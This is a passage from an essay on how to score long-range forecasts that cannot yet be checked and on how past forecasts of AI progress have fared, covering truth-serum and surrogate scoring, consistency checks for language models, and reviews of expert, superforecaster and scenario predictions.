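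In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths under thirteen hypothetical policies. Their estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues argue that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. The convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because the scoring rewarded agreement.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets people to report honest opinions on questions nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. If a share x of the group gives some answer, and the geometric mean of the predicted shares was y, everyone who gave that answer earns

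ln(x/y).

People also earn points for accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose a group is asked whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. Everyone predicts that 20% of the group will say yes, but 30% do. Those who say yes score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who say no score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

The method works because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who considers the risk high has reason to expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so they expect to earn more by saying so. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy if the group is large, everyone else is honest, and everyone starts from the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed.

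Honest answers can still be wrong. In the example, answering "yes" earns 0.41 whether or not a catastrophe ever happens. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest, but the study didn't test foresight. Lehmann's (2024) review of similar methods suggests that simple, intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and apply.

In an alternative called peer prediction, each person gives only an answer. The organiser uses that answer to forecast another person's answer, and then scores the forecast. Suppose each expert is paired with a peer, and each privately sees either warning signs of a danger or none. The organiser knows that the peer has a 70% chance of seeing warning signs if the expert sees them, and a 40% chance if the expert sees none. A report of warning signs therefore counts as a 70% forecast that the peer will report them too.

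If the peer is honest, an expert who sees warning signs expects a Brier score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for denying it. But if everyone reports warning signs regardless of what they saw, they all score 0.09, which is better than the 0.21 expected from honesty. The organiser also has to know the 70% and 40% in advance, and nobody has such figures for a new kind of danger.

### Using a substitute for the outcome

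A proxy score replaces the missing outcome with an estimate of its probability. ForecastBench already does this when it scores forecasts on unsettled market questions against the crowd's latest probability. If the true probability is q and the estimate equals q on average, the expected score for a forecast of p is

(p − q)² + variance of the estimate.

Forecasters can't affect the variance, so they do best by reporting q. But if the estimate is five percentage points too high on average, the best report is also five points too high. If a field overestimated a risk, the forecasters who overestimated it by the same amount would score best.

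Surrogate scores, which Yang Liu and colleagues developed in 2020, correct for known errors in the substitute. Suppose a panel votes on whether an event will happen. It fails to predict 30% of events that happen and wrongly predicts 10% of those that don't. A forecast of 20% would have a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't. The surrogate score is

- (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.04)/0.6 = 0.94 if the panel votes yes
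- (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64)/0.6 = −0.06 if it votes no

The 0.6 is one minus the two error rates. When the event is going to happen, the panel votes yes 70% of the time, so the average surrogate score is 0.7 × 0.94 − 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.64. The real outcome would have given the forecaster the same score.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. An organiser could measure these on questions that settle within a year, but a panel that misses 30% of next year's events may miss far more of the events in 2050. Statisticians can also estimate the rates from how often forecasters agree, but this method requires the forecasters' errors to be independent, which is probably not the case for AI because people who forecast it tend to read the same papers.

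### Linking the distant question to a nearer one

Another approach is to find an event that will settle soon and ask how it would change the long-range forecast. Suppose Lea gives an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and Max gives it 10%. They also consider an indicator that will settle by 2028.

| Forecaster | Chance of the indicator | Chance of the milestone if it happens | Chance of the milestone if it doesn't | Overall chance of the milestone |
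|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea | 80% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Max | 30% | 24% | 4% | 10% |

The overall chance must equal the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by the chance of the indicator. For Lea, that is 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.50. Lea gave the indicator a chance of 0.8 and Max gave it 0.3, so if it happens, the result favours Lea by about 2.7 to 1. She should then move to 58% and Max to 24%. They still disagree by 34 points, and the result does not show whether the indicator deserved that much weight.

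Breaking a forecast into steps can reveal disagreements that don't show in the overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of building the bomb if it does. The other has those two numbers reversed. The regime survived and tested a weapon in 2006, but both forecasters would get the same score on the original question. Scoring each step separately would show that the second was better at forecasting the regime's survival and the first was better at forecasting whether it would build the bomb.

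People can also reinterpret an indicator after it goes against them, so Tetlock and colleagues want rival schools of thought to agree in advance on how far each result should change their minds. Choosing good indicators is also difficult. In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest scoring people on how well they predict which questions other forecasters will find informative. That would help only if the other forecasters can recognise a good indicator.

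Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Governments were more likely to require masks when many people were dying, so someone who thought masks saved lives might still forecast more deaths under a mandate. For the same reason, a forecast that catastrophe is more likely if countries sign an AI treaty wouldn't mean that the treaty was harmful. To estimate a policy's effect, Karger and colleagues ask what would happen if it were introduced immediately, with everything else unchanged.

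### Finding contradictions without waiting

If a forecaster gives Trump a 50% chance of becoming president and gives someone else a 70% chance, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, whoever wins, because they add up to more than 100%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tests for such contradictions using ten logical rules. A program generates related questions, asks a model each one separately, and measures how badly the answers conflict.

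The measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The trader treats these as market prices and moves them to about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. Each bet earns or loses the logarithm of the new probability of what happened divided by the old one. If the event happens, the trader earns

ln(0.45/0.50) + ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.01.

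If it doesn't, ln(0.55/0.50) + ln(0.55/0.60) gives about the same profit, within rounding. For probabilities a for an event and b for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The formula penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points less than 100%, but the guaranteed profit is nearly six times as large.

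The researchers tested eight language models from 2024, some with different prompts, and compared their contradictions with their later Brier scores. They used one set of questions from forecasting platforms and another that a model wrote from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means forecasters with larger contradictions were less accurate.

| Check | Rule | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
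|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Both events | P(A and B) must fit with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Same probability for the same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check's strong result is less convincing because it was the best of ten on the platform questions and the number of forecasters was small. Better models may also simply be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the figures for all ten checks. A second way of measuring contradictions had higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. All of these questions settled within months, so the results don't show that consistency predicts accuracy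 over decades.

A consistent forecaster can still be wrong, because consistency only requires that their probabilities agree with each other. Someone who gives nuclear war a constant 1% chance each year should give it a 22% chance over 25 years and 63% over a century, while someone who gives it 0.1% a year should say 2.5% and 9.5%. Both sets of forecasts are consistent, but at least one is badly wrong about the risk.

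Developers can also improve consistency without improving forecasts. Researchers built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The system became more consistent on the rules they had targeted, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Using many different rules makes the test harder to cheat. For example, a program that always says 50% passes the checks on opposites and rewording, but it fails the conditional check, which requires the chance of two events both happening to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Half of 50% is 25%, and the program says 50%.

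The checks are most useful for finding forecasts that need more work. One set, built from questions on forecasting platforms, tested whether a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite were consistent. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of these checks, where failing meant a contradiction at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The researchers also released 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that settle by 2028. Those outcomes will show whether the more consistent models were also more accurate over a few years.

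### Does short-range skill last?

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, to see how well people predict events at least ten years away. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many were too vague to check, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise, but there was no good data to check them against. Few gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether the questions were hard.

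Tetlock and colleagues' study avoids most of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast which borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rows show what someone would have scored by using the frequency observed later as the forecast for every country. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

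| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because more happens in 25 years than in five, and comparing them with the base rate allows for this. The nuclear specialists' error was lower than the base rate's by about two thirds at ten years and by about half at 25. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from about a third to about a tenth, and specialists did no better than other forecasters at any horizon.

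*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators on the study, calls the nuclear specialists' success a surprise. That success rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the last two are counted twice because they were on both lists. The reported significance test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate, so it probably overstates the evidence. Tetlock chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. AI has changed much faster than national borders, so the results may not apply to it.

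The study compares groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25. The tournaments that identified superforecasters can't show this either, because most of their forecasts were for events one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy reports that superforecasters in these tournaments separated events that happened from those that didn't about as well 375 days before a question closed as they did at 125 days. Regular forecasters were no better than chance at 375 days. This suggests that skill can extend to forecasts a year ahead, but it is little evidence about forecasts twenty years ahead.

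For language models, the live evidence covers an even shorter period. FutureSearch's comparison of two scaffolds at 30 and 60 days doesn't show how fast accuracy declines. Tests of models trained only on old text could cover much longer horizons, and ForecastBench will eventually measure the decline directly. Its first three-year forecasts come due in July 2027. A fair comparison across horizons will need a separate baseline for each, as in the table above.

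## How past forecasts about AI have fared

People have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and the deadlines for many of those forecasts have passed. Few of the older forecasts included probabilities or clear criteria, so anyone scoring them now has to decide what they meant.

### Grading predictions when the answer is known

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgment. He had people read about an obscure historical event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than readers who hadn't been told it, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Someone grading old predictions about AI is subject to the same bias, which makes correct predictions look obvious and vague ones seem to describe whatever happened.

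The choice of predictions can also bias the result. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, thinks published predictions lean towards early dates because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. If so, a grader who uses published predictions will find more missed deadlines than one who uses a survey of all researchers.

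*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and when someone predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala also suggest ways to get a testable claim out of a philosophical argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a certain logical statement about itself. They replace this with the prediction that self-reference will cause problems that programmers of advanced AI have to deal with. That version is easier to check, but it is much weaker, and Lucas might not accept it. A grader who knows how AI turned out could choose a version that makes Lucas right or one that makes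 him wrong.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result was that experts did no better than anyone else. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did a similar share of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread the spreadsheet behind the comparison. The column they took to mark experts apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

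When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the predictor's actual field, 54% of those from people working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither researchers nor futurists. This removes the evidence that expertise made no difference, though it doesn't show which group was right. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

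### Science-fiction writers and futurists

In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky (2022) asked whether thoughtful people can predict technology decades ahead. He commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking how their predictions had turned out. This is a fairer test than picking people famous for being right, though good predictions may have helped keep the three famous.

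Arb searched only the writers' nonfiction, covering about a third of it in 475 files. It graded each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). It also offered readers $5 for each correction. Karnofsky looked mainly at predictions for at least 30 years ahead and found that Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%. He considers Asimov's record impressive because so many of the predictions weren't obvious.

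That conclusion depends on the difficulty ratings, and hindsight affects those too. A grader in 2022 has to imagine how surprising portable screens seemed in 1964. Arb lowered its difficulty rating for one of Clarke's correct predictions after Karnofsky had drafted his essay, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. To reduce the effect of hindsight, graders could rate difficulty from documents of the time, without knowing which predictions came true.

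In *Futurist predictions*, Luu objects that Karnofsky left out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. If a writer had 40 hits, 20 near misses and 40 failures, leaving out the near misses would raise the score from 40% to 50%. Luu also found statements among the hits that no event could prove wrong, such as one that the computer's ability to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest".

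The same forecaster can get very different grades. A widely repeated claim is that 86% of 147 of Kurzweil's predictions were correct, but when Luu checked the list cited for that claim, only 7% were. Volunteers separately rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a five-point scale, and 12% of all their ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 (3%) came out closest to "true". The volunteers had skipped many predictions, so the 12% partly reflects which ones they chose to rate.

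Luu's comparison has a selection problem because he took the futurists from a Wikipedia list but added the successful predictors, including Bill Gates, from memory. He acknowledges the problem, but it weakens his finding that deep knowledge of a subject is what makes predictions accurate.

Forecasts with deadlines are easier to grade. The yearly State of AI Report makes roughly ten checkable predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. It is hard to say whether this is good, because the predictions don't come with probabilities and a forecaster could raise its hit rate just by making safer predictions.

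### Steinhardt's contest on mathematics and exam questions

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, avoided most of these problems by setting the questions and asking for probabilities in advance. In August 2021 he had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
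|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school to professional exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Only performance on the robustness test, which used altered images, was worse than expected. The MATH forecasts turned out to be too low, but Steinhardt had written in 2021 that they seemed surprisingly high to him.

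The MATH result also depended on a single day. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for 2025 is stronger evidence that the forecasters underestimated progress. They expected a score of about 52% that year, and AI nearly reached it three years early.

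In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) graded the next round of forecasts, including his own public ones from July 2022. The best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The MATH result fell within Hypermind's forecast range, but Hypermind again missed on MMLU. Its median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two models available at the time would give 74.2%.

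The question's rules also affected how accurate Steinhardt's forecast looked. The team that reached 69.6% had another method that scored about ten points higher, but it didn't count because it used training data that the rules excluded. If that method had counted, the forecast would have looked too cautious.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential-risk tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. The tournament participants predicted scores for 2024, so he could compare their predictions only with Metaculus's 2023 forecasts. He notes that his own place in the ranking is based on two questions.

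### What superforecasters and experts gave for AI gold

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The tournament's 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. Four of those questions cover AI capabilities, and the table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

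| Outcome | Date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 2024 | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | By mid-2025 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Some of them started from old information. In the first stage, they gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would pass 55% in 2024, apparently because they had missed Minerva's result of 50%.

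If the four questions were independent, these outcomes would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that would probably be wrong on all of them. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the four questions would be worth about 1.3 independent ones, and the odds would fall to roughly 4 to 1. This is some evidence that AI experts were better at forecasting AI, but far weaker evidence than four independent questions would provide.

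Superforecasters were closer than experts on two climate technologies, both of which progressed more slowly than either group expected. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters may expect less change than experts do, which hurt their accuracy on AI but helped it on climate technology.

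Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also tested a rule that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters didn't beat it. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, where such a rule does well, so the result doesn't show that trend lines were best for AI. Extending the trend in MATH scores from before June 2022 would have missed the jump from 7% to 50%.

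More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, in one of several AI Impacts surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a US university mathematics contest. Their median answer was 2050, about 34 years away. In November 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, more than any human entrant. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years, but none did.

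In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 27 years. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed the announcement on 21 November. How well the proof fits the survey question depends on how much human help the question allows, but the median now looks much too late. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the same hypothesis as their example of something nobody knows how to date. They argued that results that take steady work are much easier to predict than results that need a new insight.

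The Putnam, the olympiad, the MATH benchmark and the Riemann hypothesis all involve mathematics. Together they are strong evidence that AI became good at mathematics sooner than most forecasters expected, but much weaker evidence about whether the same forecasters will be wrong about robots or the economy.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. In results published in February 2026, participants forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' baseline on ForecastBench. The median was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July, the institute thought that several systems had probably matched the baseline. The forecasts were about beating it, so they remain unresolved, but the expert and public medians already look too late.

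Even if the superforecasters turn out to be the closest, they may not have understood AI best. Good Judgment notes that many survey participants doubted that the milestone would mean much. One said that with so many systems tested, one would eventually pass the mark by chance. Participants could therefore forecast an early date because they expect AI to improve quickly or because they think the test is easy to beat, and the outcome won't show which reason was right.

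### What 421 people expected of 2025

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest website surveyed 421 people about AI's progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that most respondents had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people, which is far faster progress than the public expected.

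The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median respondent expected. The baseline includes scores from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced shortly before the survey.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain as share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
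| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021 and 2022. The median forecast was almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench had thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Others hadn't extended the existing trend. Several forecasters expected SWE-bench scores to rise quickly because companies work hard to do well on it.

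The five results aren't independent, since a better model usually does better on all of them. If 2025 had been a slow year, the same forecasts might all have been too high. But the misses on SWE-bench and Cybench went in opposite directions, so a single trend can't explain both.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. Three decisions by one company are too few to judge anyone by, but the low figure for weapons is consistent with a study cited by Epoch AI, in which superforecasters and biology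 experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help people with biology.

The largest error was in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. It actually grew 4.8 times.

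But respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

In at least one case, forecasts for 2026 again look too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews one forecaster's predictions from that January, including the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. By early March, that forecast already seemed clearly too conservative. The forecaster had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That prediction seemed to have failed after AI proved dozens of theorems, but the result was more ambiguous on review.

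### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. They estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for one year takes about a year and a half.

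| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. They averaged within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They think computing power is less informative about the pace of AI than direct measures of what AI can do. That view is reasonable, and their method gives them a worse grade than equal weighting would.

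For one measure, it wasn't clear which forecast to grade. The team had published a graph forecasting the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but the graph contained an error. Progress ran at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind the graph. Someone could therefore praise or criticise the scenario by choosing which number to cite.

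Another problem was that the starting estimate changed. The team had estimated how much AI was speeding up AI companies' software research in early 2025. It later lowered that estimate, partly because the evaluator METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The team's estimate of the speed-up at the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that the grade was arguably too harsh, because the speed-up had grown during the year, though from a lower level than the team first estimated.

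Most of the scenario's descriptions held up better. The scenario predicted that computer-using assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming, and both happened. But claims like these are the most vulnerable to hindsight bias, and the graders had written these ones themselves. They concede that a passage about how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

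The scenario's main predictions are still open. The version of the model used for the grading predicts that AI will first outperform the best programmers in March 2027. AI Forecast Ledger tracks that forecast and lists relevant news. In November 2026, for instance, Anthropic said that its Mythos model had got Claude running on another manufacturer's chips in three days with almost no human help. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the team noted that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. The pace measured over 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to 2026.

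### Did forecasters mostly expect too little?

Generalist forecasters in 2021 and 2022 greatly underestimated the progress of language models. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also underestimated progress in mathematics. People who followed AI closely in 2025 erred in different directions. The median AI Digest respondent was close on benchmarks but much too low on revenue, while the AI 2027 team overestimated the pace of progress.

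Whether AI seems to be moving faster or slower than expected can depend on which forecast is quoted. Revenue is the best example because several forecasts cover it. It was almost double the AI Digest median and slightly above the AI 2027 figure, but well below what Leopold Aschenbrenner had sketched in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series that predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts his sketch at a run rate of about $100 billion, compared with roughly $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic in spring 2026.

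No type of forecaster did best in every case. AI experts beat superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, but those questions amount to little more than one independent test. The Metaculus crowd did well in Steinhardt's second round, on two questions. Trend lines were hard to beat on the tournament's mixed questions and would have helped on Cybench, but they failed on MATH in 2022 and on revenue in 2025. Steinhardt's method for 2023 may be the most useful to copy. He looked at the trend, listed the improvements researchers were likely to make, and estimated how much each would add. He also published his reasoning, so he could later see he had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data.

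### What benchmark forecasts leave out

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outdo humans at every job by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected this later. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore don't show that a forecaster understands how AI will affect the world, and we can't yet use them to judge whose view of the next decade is better.

People can agree on benchmarks and still disagree on how much they matter. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. A crucial difference is that Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker sign of progress. METR's trial gives some support to his view, because AI tools slowed experienced programmers down even though models already did well on coding tests. RE-Bench is also a limited guide to real AI research, because its tasks are self-contained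 and give quick feedback, while real research involves huge codebases and many jobs at once.

Most respondents underestimated revenue growth even though their benchmark forecasts were roughly right. So AI's wider effects can be larger or smaller than test scores suggest, and forecasters need practice predicting those effects directly. That requires more yearly questions about employment, productivity, spending and accidents that can be answered with regularly collected figures.

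### Language models forecasting AI

There is very little evidence about how well language models forecast AI itself. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI experts have predicted AI better than superforecasters have, and gives this as a reason to discount the low odds that two commercial systems gave for a treaty to slow AI down. The tournament results support the claim about human forecasters, but they don't show that language models share the superforecasters' weakness.

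In the clearest case with a known outcome, the best human and machine forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem in 2026, and AI solved one. One in twenty of a well-calibrated forecaster's 5% forecasts will come true, and this one became well known because it did.

Models may be too cautious when forecasting AI progress. Their training data describe older AI systems, so unless they search carefully, they may underestimate what current ones can do. Metaculus also reminds its bots in their prompt that the world mostly changes slowly, which is good advice for most questions but may not be for questions about AI.

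Metaculus could check this with its existing data by comparing bots and Pros separately on questions about AI, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by March. The comparison would need many seasons, because each season will have few AI questions and a single surprising model release could settle several of them. It would also help to separate questions about what AI can do from questions about what AI companies and governments will do, since cautious forecasts were right about the March filing and wrong about the mathematics.
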